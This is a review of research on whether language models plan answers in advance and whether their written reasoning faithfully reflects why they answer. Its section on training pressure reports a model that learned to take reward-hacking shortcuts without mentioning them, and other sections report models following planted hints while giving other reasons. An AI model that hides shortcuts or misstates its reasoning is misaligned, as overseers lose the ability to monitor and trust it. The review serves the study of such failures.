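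In couplets, by contrast, the models had information about the rhyme in advance but seldom built the second line around it. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger Qwen3 models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas they rhymed about 60% of the time without interference. The middle of the second line also changed, but not in a way that prepared for the new ending. With the new rhyme still strengthened, a model was about as likely to complete it after the original words as after the altered ones. Near the end of the second line, the model took the rhyme sound from the first.

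A model that can look back has less need to plan, which makes it easy to misread what its activations contain. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break. In the largest models of three families, the probes did much better there than at later positions. This shows only that the information is present, so they then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme.

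In Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, up to 63% of the completions switched to the other rhyme. Almost none did in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Those two models changed their rhyme only when the researchers altered the activations at the last word of the first line, so they evidently used that word directly and did not use the information at the line break. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 was the largest of the three. The 63% is a rough figure because the experiment covered only five pairs of poems, with 20 samples each.

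In tests on four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, Jacopin found no plan at the line break. Adding a word's feature there made that word the first of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but left the rhyme at the end unchanged. Replacing all the activations at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not a refutation, because the models were at least a hundred times smaller and the method of finding features was different.

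Results from the Jacobian lens on Sonnet 4.5, a newer and more capable model, support this. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens detected "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned word had changed the word before it, as Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires. This is a single example, but removing the patterns that the lens detects also made Anthropic's model worse at rhyming than a much smaller, intact model.

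### Secret words and numbers

In a guessing game, a model has to keep its answer hidden, whereas a rhyme it chooses soon appears in the text. Asked to think of a word and answer questions about it, a model could choose "otter" at the start and answer every question about otters. It could also choose no word and give each question a reply that fits the earlier ones. The other player couldn't tell the difference as long as some word still fitted all the replies.

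Consistency scores do not show whether a model has settled on an answer or is only avoiding contradiction. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose a secret noun from a list of 80 to 100 and answer up to 20 yes-or-no questions about it. A model lost only if it contradicted itself. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro avoided contradicting itself in 95.5% of games and Flash-Lite, the cheapest version, did so in 82.5%, but a model that never chose a word could have achieved the same scores.

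Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, found a way to test for the choice itself. They asked a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. A fixed reply then stated that it had done so, and the researchers asked whether the number was, say, 4. They put each of the ten possible questions 200 times, always in a new conversation. If the model chooses one number before it sees the question and answers honestly, its rates of saying yes must add up to 1:

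$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes to } i) = 1$$

For example, a model that chose 7 in 60% of conversations and 3 in the other 40% would answer yes to 7 at a rate of 0.6, to 3 at a rate of 0.4, and never to any other number.

| Model | Sum of the ten rates |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 1.20 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1.09 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 |
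| o3-mini | 0.21 |
| o4-mini | 0.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 |

Eleven of the 17 models scored below 0.05. They answered "no" to nearly every number from 1 to 10, although they had supposedly chosen one. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models were instead judging whether a guess in such a game is likely to be right. With ten numbers a guess is usually wrong, so "no" is plausible each time, even though the replies contradict one another when taken together.

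A sum close to 1 does not prove that a model made a choice. The text before the question was identical in every trial, and the network makes no random draws while reading it, so a silent choice should have been the same number each time. Yet GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials and to 6 in 20%. At a temperature of 0.1, it came close to the expected pattern, saying yes to 7 in 89.5% of trials, but a simple bias towards 7, which people also have, would give the same result. Changing the range showed that GPT-4o was not reliably choosing one number. With only the numbers 1 to 3, its rates added up to 2.18, so it must often have been ready to say yes to more than one number. With the numbers 1 to 30, they added up to 0.

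Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about whether it was heavier, longer or harder than other things. It contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and answered all 250 without a contradiction in 13.5% of games. The smaller GPT-4o mini never did. The researchers attribute the contradictions to the lack of a fixed object, but one of their controls weakens this explanation. When they told GPT-4o at every step which object to think of, it still reached the end in only 21% of games. Adding the correct rankings of weight, length and so on raised this to 27.5%. So most of the contradictions would have occurred even with a fixed object, because the model got individual comparisons wrong.

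Their last game was a mind-reading trick. The model thinks of four numbers, then doubles the list, rearranges it, sets one number aside and discards others as instructed. If it carries out every step correctly, the last number left equals the one it set aside. Without written reasoning, most models managed this in fewer than 6% of trials, and the best, the largest Llama, in 26%. Some of these successes may have been luck, since a model can pass by giving the same favourite number twice. With written reasoning, the models could put the numbers in the text instead of holding them silently, and o3-mini succeeded in 97% of trials and DeepSeek-R1 in all 150.

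Huang and colleagues conclude that language models cannot maintain a hidden choice, but evidence from inside newer models suggests a narrower conclusion. Anthropic's researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. At the last token before the name, the lens showed "soccer" in the model's internal activity, and replacing it with "rugby" changed the reply. Because this reading came just before the answer, the model may not have chosen a sport until then.

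In another test from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and made it begin its reply by claiming to have noticed one. It was most likely to name an elephant, and "elephant" had already been prominent in the lens while the model was reading the message. When the researchers added the pattern for "lightning" during the message, the model reported lightning at the right place in its reply and not before. It named the added concept in most trials. A network can therefore hold an unwritten word from earlier in a conversation and use it in a later answer. The older models in the guessing game may have failed because they never picked a number, even if they could have kept one.

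## Whether written reasoning gives the real grounds for an answer

A model that writes out its reasoning can put its candidate answers in the text instead of keeping track of them internally. Asked who first flew the Atlantic non-stop, it might write down Lindbergh's date, 1927, and Alcock and Brown's, 1919, and then reject Lindbergh. It could write the same text whether it used the dates to choose between the candidates or had already settled on Alcock and Brown and added the dates as support.

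Stated reasoning is faithful if it matches what actually determined the answer. A chain of thought is post-hoc if it was written to justify an answer that was already settled, so any weighing of alternatives in it had no effect on the result. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that post-hoc reasoning is not necessarily unfaithful. It can still happen to give the true grounds for the answer, and a chain that does affect the answer can leave some of them out.

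Nobody can read the true grounds for an answer directly from the network, so most tests change something, such as the question or the written reasoning, and measure the effect on the answer.

### Planted hints

In one test, a model answers a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the models they tested followed hints such as an expert's supposed opinion but gave other reasons for their answers.

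Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

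Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, on 498 exam and graduate science questions. Five of the hints added text to the question, and Young tried each of these on every model with every question, for 5,976 runs per hint. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning presented the hint as something the answer depended on.

| What the hint claimed | Answers that switched to the hinted option | Share of these in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint |
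|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert at Stanford believes this option is correct | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data label gives this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found this option by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The first row bears most directly on self-consistency, because a model that switches to an option because it supposedly chose it before is making its answers agree with one another. About two thirds of the chains did not give the supposed earlier choice as a reason. The models followed this hint in only about 11% of attempts, and some of those switches may have come from the change in wording alone, which would count as unacknowledged.

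The rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75% of the hints in this study and 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, gave 97.3% for the expert hint instead of 53.9%. Apparently many chains mentioned the professor without giving the opinion as a reason for the answer.

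Rates also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the variation. Training for reasoning seems to help, as *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention planted cues significantly more often than other models. However, someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of these mentions. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers.

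A model that leaves a hint out of its written reasoning may still have compared possible answers. For example, it could sensibly weigh an expert's opinion against its own calculation and then not mention the opinion. If the model had derived its reasoning steps from the answer, that would be stronger evidence against a comparison.

In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", Anthropic's researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in a case where its written reasoning did not give the real grounds for its answer. A user asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and mentioned having got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which does lead to 4. The trace showed that it had reached 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4. This single example shows that models can do this, but not how often they do.

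### Reversed questions

Hints are artificial, and a model might behave differently without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models ordinary questions in two versions, with the names swapped. When X and Y differ in size, a model contradicts itself if it gives the same answer to "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?"

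In one pair of questions, researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro. The model placed the river in India, in the northern hemisphere, and the salt flat in Argentina, in the southern, and correctly answered no. In a separate conversation, they asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The same facts make the answer yes, but the model answered no again, writing that the two places were on different continents, so neither was south of the other in any meaningful sense. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

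The full test had 4,834 pairs of questions about matters such as the length of books, the release dates of films and the position of towns. The researchers kept to fairly obscure items and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 points.
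- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

The last two conditions filter out isolated mistakes and keep the errors that a general lean towards one word would explain.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 1.84% |
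| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and even then the better ones seldom failed. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering, so unclear questions could account for part of the lowest figures. Chance explains less, because 76% of the unfaithful pairs from eight of the more faithful models still met the conditions when the researchers collected 100 responses per question instead of ten.

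More reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose from 0.04% to 0.25% when it could use up to 64,000 tokens. It failed to commit to an answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions with the smaller limit and on 6.5% with the larger one. In some of these cases, the longer reasoning ended with made-up grounds for answering yes or no.

The model could have recalled different facts in each conversation and reasoned properly from them. Arcuschin and colleagues found that in the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved only changed facts, such as two release dates for the same film. But in about 18% of the pairs, the model used the same facts and changed its argument, as Gemini did about the salt flat, which differences in recall cannot explain. Probes also detected part of the lean in the model's activations before the reasoning began.

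So in these cases the form of the question seems to have favoured one word, and the model then produced an argument for it. The experiment does not show this for the great majority of pairs, where the answer may well have depended on the facts.

### Shortened and damaged reasoning

If an answer depends on a chain of thought, damaging the chain should sometimes change the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 on an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut each chain short at each successive sentence and made the model answer immediately. In another, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

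In one of their questions, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. In its original reasoning, the model multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and got 7.2%, the correct option. The researchers then changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning but not in the question. The model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer clearly depended on the written calculation, since the question still contained the right figure.

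The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on the three easiest sets, all school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, the set of algebra problems that included the television question. Without reasoning, the model already got 96% of the easiest science questions right, but only 28% of the algebra problems. Reasoning raised the algebra score to 43%. This fits the idea that models reason after the fact mainly when they can answer without reasoning.

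Comparing models of different sizes supported the same conclusion. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. Addition problems gave a cleaner test because the researchers could control the difficulty. On these problems, reasoning changed the answer less often with larger models and easier sums.

Two further checks tested whether the chains helped for some reason other than their content. Rows of dots with the same number of tokens brought no gain in accuracy, and rewording the chains made almost no difference. The benefit therefore came from the chains' content, not from the extra computation or information hidden in the phrasing.

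This test can show whether an answer depends on the written chain, but not whether the model used the chain to choose between candidates. An answer that stays the same under these changes could still rest on a comparison the network made before writing the first sentence. Nor does a changed answer show that the model compared candidates. In the television problem, the model followed a single line of calculation to its end and did not compare 7.2% with the other options.

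### False support for an early answer

When a model begins with "yes" or "no", it gives its answer before its explanation, and the explanation then has to fit that answer. For example, a model that has wrongly named Lindbergh as the first person to fly the Atlantic non-stop might add, to stay consistent, that Alcock and Brown stopped on the way, even though it would reject that claim if asked about their flight separately.

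In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 87%. *Towards Reliable Medical Question Answering* (2024) attributes these errors to the model committing to a yes or no that the rest of its text then has to match.

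The explanation is consistent with the answer the model has already given, but it conflicts with what the model would output in a fresh conversation. A model that selected the answer most consistent with its other claims would have used those claims before answering. The result concerns older models that answered before reasoning, whereas reasoning models write their reasoning first.

Putting the reasoning first does not remove the problem entirely. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unjustified steps in correct solutions to 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers $n$ there are positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with

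$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found that $n = 1$ works. For $n = 2$ it tried only $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, which gives 14 on the left and would need $c^2 = 3.5$. It then stated that a careful examination had ruled out every larger $n$. The final answer, 1, is correct, but the written work does not prove it.

In a separate conversation, the same model called that step invalid. The strongest models tested, including DeepSeek-R1, could generally recognise such steps in their own work. As with the false claims in the older study, the models had accepted steps that they could reject when checking them separately. Reasoning models took these shortcuts less often than ordinary models from the same developer. The samples were small. A model might also guess the right answer or reach it by sound reasoning that it did not write down.

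It is also possible to make the early commitment deliberate. Developers sometimes give a model both a question and its answer and ask for reasoning that connects them, so that they can train another model on the result. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how far a visible answer steers such reasoning. At each token, they compared the model's uncertainty about what comes next with and without the answer in view:

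$$\text{steering} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(U_i - V_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the reasoning. $U_i$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for token $i$ given only the question and the reasoning so far, and $V_i$ is the entropy when the answer is also given. Entropy is high when many next tokens are about equally likely and zero when one is certain. A large average difference between the two means the answer influences the choice of words throughout the reasoning.

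When the model was told not to reveal the answer until the end, fewer of the answer's words appeared in the reasoning, but the answer steered the reasoning more, by the experiment's measure. The model apparently had to keep track of the answer to avoid mentioning it. The reasoning therefore depended more on the answer, while a reader would find less evidence that it was post hoc. Because the researchers supplied the answer in advance, the experiment does not measure how often models settle on an answer early without being given one.

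### When training discourages open admissions

Training can have a similar effect to that instruction. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any released model.

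Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

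If the two measures of hacking are comparable, for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 by the end, and the number it did not mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. In a similar run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused it to mention a smaller share of them. Dragan and Popa cite this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

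The same pressure could affect evidence about how models choose answers. If training rewarded reasoning that looked balanced, a model might learn to write about several candidates whether or not it had weighed them. Google's run showed that a model's method and what it writes about that method can change in opposite directions, but it did not test the effect of rewarding balanced-looking reasoning.

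### What an omission can and cannot show

Hint studies usually treat a chain of thought as unfaithful if it leaves out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A chain can be faithful but incomplete, since a few sentences cannot contain everything that happened in the network. Leaving out the hint proves that the chain is incomplete, but not that the rest of the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

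They first replaced each chain that had failed the hint test with three dots. This changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many of their settings, and 60% of the time in one. So some of the supposedly unfaithful chains did affect the answer, although in most settings the majority did not.

They then drew more samples. If a model leaves out a hint only because it cannot mention everything, some of its other chains should include it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the small model Gemma 3 4B mentioned it in at least one of 16 chains about 90% of the time. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each chain would be enough to produce it. For hints hidden in data labels or marked with black squares, extra samples hardly made the smaller models more likely to mention the hint at least once, which suggests that they were not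 leaving those hints out at random.

Their best evidence separates two routes by which a hint can act. It can influence the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains written in response to each, with no mention of the hint in $c_h$, and let $p_h$ be the probability of the hinted answer. The direct and indirect effects are then

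$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

$$\text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers removed the hint from the question but kept the chain of reasoning that the model had written with the hint present. If the reasoning did not affect the answer, this chain would have no more effect than one written without the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. For one of them, Llama 3 8B, it was larger than the direct effect on two of the sets.

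That is good evidence against the claim that such reasoning does nothing, but it does not show that the reasoning compares the options fairly. A one-sided argument for the hinted option would also produce an indirect effect. The chains often worked by lowering the probability of the other options, which either a fair or a biased comparison would do. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether the model could have rejected the hinted option if the argument had gone against it.

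Recent benchmarks try to record different kinds of unfaithful reasoning separately. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models. They distinguished post-hoc reasoning, which justifies an answer already chosen, from chains that look coherent but have become disconnected from the question or the answer. About 42% of the unfaithful chains were post-hoc and 58% were disconnected. A disconnected chain might skip a step or contain a contradiction even though the answer was not chosen in advance.

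They also kept faithfulness apart from correctness:

| | Faithful reasoning | Unfaithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

Experts judged the reasoning unfaithful in 23% of cases with a correct answer and 52% of those with a wrong one. Reasoning that looks sound is therefore some evidence that the answer is right, but the experts also judged the reasoning faithful for 189 wrong answers. They saw only the text, and the sign of unfaithfulness they found most often was a skipped step. The model could equally have carried out that step without writing it down.

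In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five small models answer each question with and without a chain of thought, and recorded which concepts were active inside the network as they answered. They then removed the concepts common to both runs and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Removing these usually had a much larger effect than removing others, so the shared concepts evidently helped determine the answer. Some of the important ones never appeared in the written reasoning.

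The researchers also found that the two runs, with and without reasoning, generally shared many concepts, but a high overlap made a large effect on the answer only 8% more likely than usual. A chain of reasoning can therefore involve the same ideas as a direct answer without those ideas having much effect on the answer. The researchers included only questions on which the model gave the same answer in both runs. The test can therefore show that an answer had similar grounds both times, but it doesn't cover cases where reasoning changed which candidate the model chose.

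## When the answer is fixed during reasoning and what rechecking changes

A chain of thought can help a model choose between candidate answers only while more than one is still possible. If the model would give the same answer after its first sentence as after its last, the text in between may check or justify that answer, but it did not select it. Researchers have therefore looked for the point where a model's answer stops changing, and counted how often models change a stated answer when they recheck it.

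### How researchers track an answer

One way to find when a model fixes its answer is forced answering, in which researchers cut its chain of thought short and make it answer, as Lanham and colleagues did. Doing this at many points in the same chain shows when the answer last changed. If the question is multiple choice, researchers can also read the probability of each option to see whether another was nearly as likely.

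The other is a probe, which predicts the model's final answer from the network's activations while the model is still writing. Researchers train it on responses labelled with their final answers, then apply it at any point in new responses.

Both methods try to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong. To test whether the written reasoning reveals that answer equally well, researchers can give the text so far to a second model, called a monitor, and ask which answer the text indicates.

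### Recall questions and hard science questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used all three methods on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They tested the models on two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

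On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start, while the monitor could not name it until later. On the science questions, all three methods started much lower and generally improved together. The researchers summarised the difference by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose:

$$\text{gap} = \text{average of } \left|\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}\right|$$

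Here $\Delta$ is the slope of a method's accuracy in each twentieth of the response. A gap near 0 means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the activations do.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

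Boppana and colleagues call reasoning with a large gap "performative". In one example, R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's final answer with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence did not change.

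A large gap does not prove that the reasoning was useless. The monitor outputs an answer only once the text has indicated one, so a model that had a strong favourite and then properly checked the other options would show a gap too. Stopping the reasoning early gives better evidence of whether it mattered. When the researchers ended R1's reasoning as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, R1 kept 97% of its accuracy on the recall questions and used 68% fewer tokens. For most of these questions, the remaining text evidently made no difference to the result.

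Rechecking did make a difference in a question about Python. The probe's confidence in one option rose to 90% as R1 worked through the choices. R1 then identified the question as being about Python 3, whose syntax differs from Python 2, and both R1's text and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

Boppana and colleagues counted each time R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation in its responses to the recall questions. In the 215 responses where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, about one step in 50 was such a moment, compared with about one in 22 in the other 307 responses. This pattern is weaker than their claim that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot.

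The timing was not consistent either. On recall questions, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider soon after a shift in the probe's prediction, but on science questions it was not. GPT-OSS tended to reconsider in its text before the prediction shifted. Reconsidering in the text is therefore somewhat correlated with internal uncertainty, though difficult questions could cause both.

### Steering an early decision

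An early signal might predict the answer without affecting it. Researchers can test for an effect by altering the signal, which is called steering, and checking whether the answer changes.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests that came with a list of software tools. Each model had to decide whether to call a tool. A probe could predict this decision before the first token of reasoning, scoring above 0.9 for both models on both sets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score dropped early in the reasoning but was close to 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

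For the steering, the researchers averaged the activations from just before the reasoning in cases that ended with a tool call, and subtracted the average for cases that did not. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activations:

$$v = \mu_{\text{tool}} - \mu_{\text{no tool}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ stands for the original activations and $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the steering. At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and the direction. Steering with a vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

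When steering changed the model's decision, the written reasoning often supported the new one. A user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it had no way to play music. With steering, it noted the same mismatch but still concluded that it should set the volume to 100. Reasoning did not make the model less susceptible to steering. On one set of requests, the strongest steering made Qwen3-4B add a tool call in 62% of cases when it reasoned first and in 29% when it did not.

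*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports similar tests on five small models that had no special training for reasoning. Each of the four tasks had two possible answers, and the probe read the activations at the last token before the chain of thought.

| Task | Probe's score across the five models |
|---|---|
| Does a statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988 to 1.000 |
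| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688 to 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning was most useful. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B there from 65.4% to 89.6%, but hardly changed its accuracy on anachronisms.

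Steering along the probe's direction reversed answers more often than steering equally strongly in an unrelated direction. Some of the steered models invented a fact to support the new answer. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a sentence about him plausible. Others stated true premises and then gave an answer that did not follow from them.

Neither experiment proves that the model had settled on an answer before reasoning. The researchers steered the model throughout its response, including at the answer tokens, so they may have changed the answer directly. Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model. The probe predicted its answers with some success, but steering seldom changed them.

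### Answers that form step by step

In arithmetic, models usually settle on an answer late in their reasoning. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) had two small Qwen 2.5 models solve 200 school-level word problems and forced them to give an answer after each reasoning step.

| Reasoning before the forced answer | Correct, 3-billion-parameter model | Correct, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
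| None | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| One step | 2% | 2% |
| Two steps | 14% | 8% |
| Three steps | 27% | 14% |
| Four steps | 24% | 16% |
| The whole chain | 56% | 49% |

After the first step, the models could correctly answer only 3.5% and 4.1% of the problems they eventually got right. Garcia counted only correct early answers, so these figures would not include cases where a model immediately settled on a wrong number and kept it.

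The kind of task explains much of the contrast with the steering experiments. A model can often tell from the prompt whether any of the tools fits the request, and with only two options a guess is right about half the time. In a word problem, the model has to calculate a number, which it would almost never get right by guessing. Differences between models cannot fully explain the contrast, because R1 behaved differently on recall and science questions, and Cox and colleagues found a similar contrast between tasks within each of their models.

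When the answer is fixed also depends on the model's ability. Boppana and colleagues applied their probe to smaller models trained on R1's outputs. On the recall questions where R1's answer was readable almost immediately, the probe's accuracy for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. One model may have to work out an answer that another can recall from memory.

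Some decisions form very late. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model choosing whether to act or abstain. For the first three quarters of the reasoning, a probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68, no better than a baseline that used only the text. At the end the probe scored 0.976, although by then it could have been detecting an explanation the model had already written.

Models can also settle on an answer suddenly. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of the answer after each step in several families of reasoning models. The models typically went from short-lived guesses to a stable, high-confidence answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps did not change the answer's probability. Stopping once the answer had stabilised shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance.

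A model can settle on an answer early and still be wrong. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracked the probability of each option on questions about images that a model had answered wrongly. Before any reasoning, the correct option was slightly more probable on average. After the first quarter of the reasoning, the wrong option was more probable, and it remained so to the end. Because the sample excluded every question the model got right, it cannot show how often later reasoning corrects a wrong answer.

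### Why a predictable answer may still be open

Suppose a model names Lindbergh in nine out of ten responses to the question about the first non-stop Atlantic flight. A probe that always predicts "Lindbergh" will be right 90% of the time, even if the model compares Lindbergh with Alcock and Brown before answering in every response.

On the anachronism task, Cox and colleagues' probe could predict a model's answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began. Yet when the researchers replaced a correct chain of thought with one containing a misleading mistake, every model changed its answer more than half the time. Replacing the chain with three dots had much less effect, so the models did not need the reasoning to reach an answer on this task.

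A probe may also be picking up something other than the answer, so an accurate early prediction doesn't show that the model already has one. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) found that a probe could predict after only four tokens of reasoning whether Qwen3-8B would solve a maths problem, with a score of 0.84. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so recognising an easy problem would be enough to predict success fairly well. The score fell to 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group. David also limited responses to 512 tokens, and more than a third reached that limit, so the probe may partly have predicted which ones would finish.

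Another possibility is that the probe detects a word the model is about to write. A chain of thought might mention option B in its next sentence only to reject it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) argues that a probe placed just before such a mention may be detecting the mention, and that even a strong signal for the final answer does not show when the model committed to it. On MMLU questions, however, with the type of probe that Boppana and colleagues used, the signal for the final answer in Qwen3-8B was stronger than the signal for the upcoming mention. This supports their result for recall questions, but not for every kind of problem.

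Another weakness of forced answering is that it produces an answer even when the model has not reached one. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, interrupted two reasoning models at the same points with two differently worded requests for an answer. The two requests produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the final third. The wording should make little difference once a model has settled on an answer, so many of the early answers were probably placeholders.

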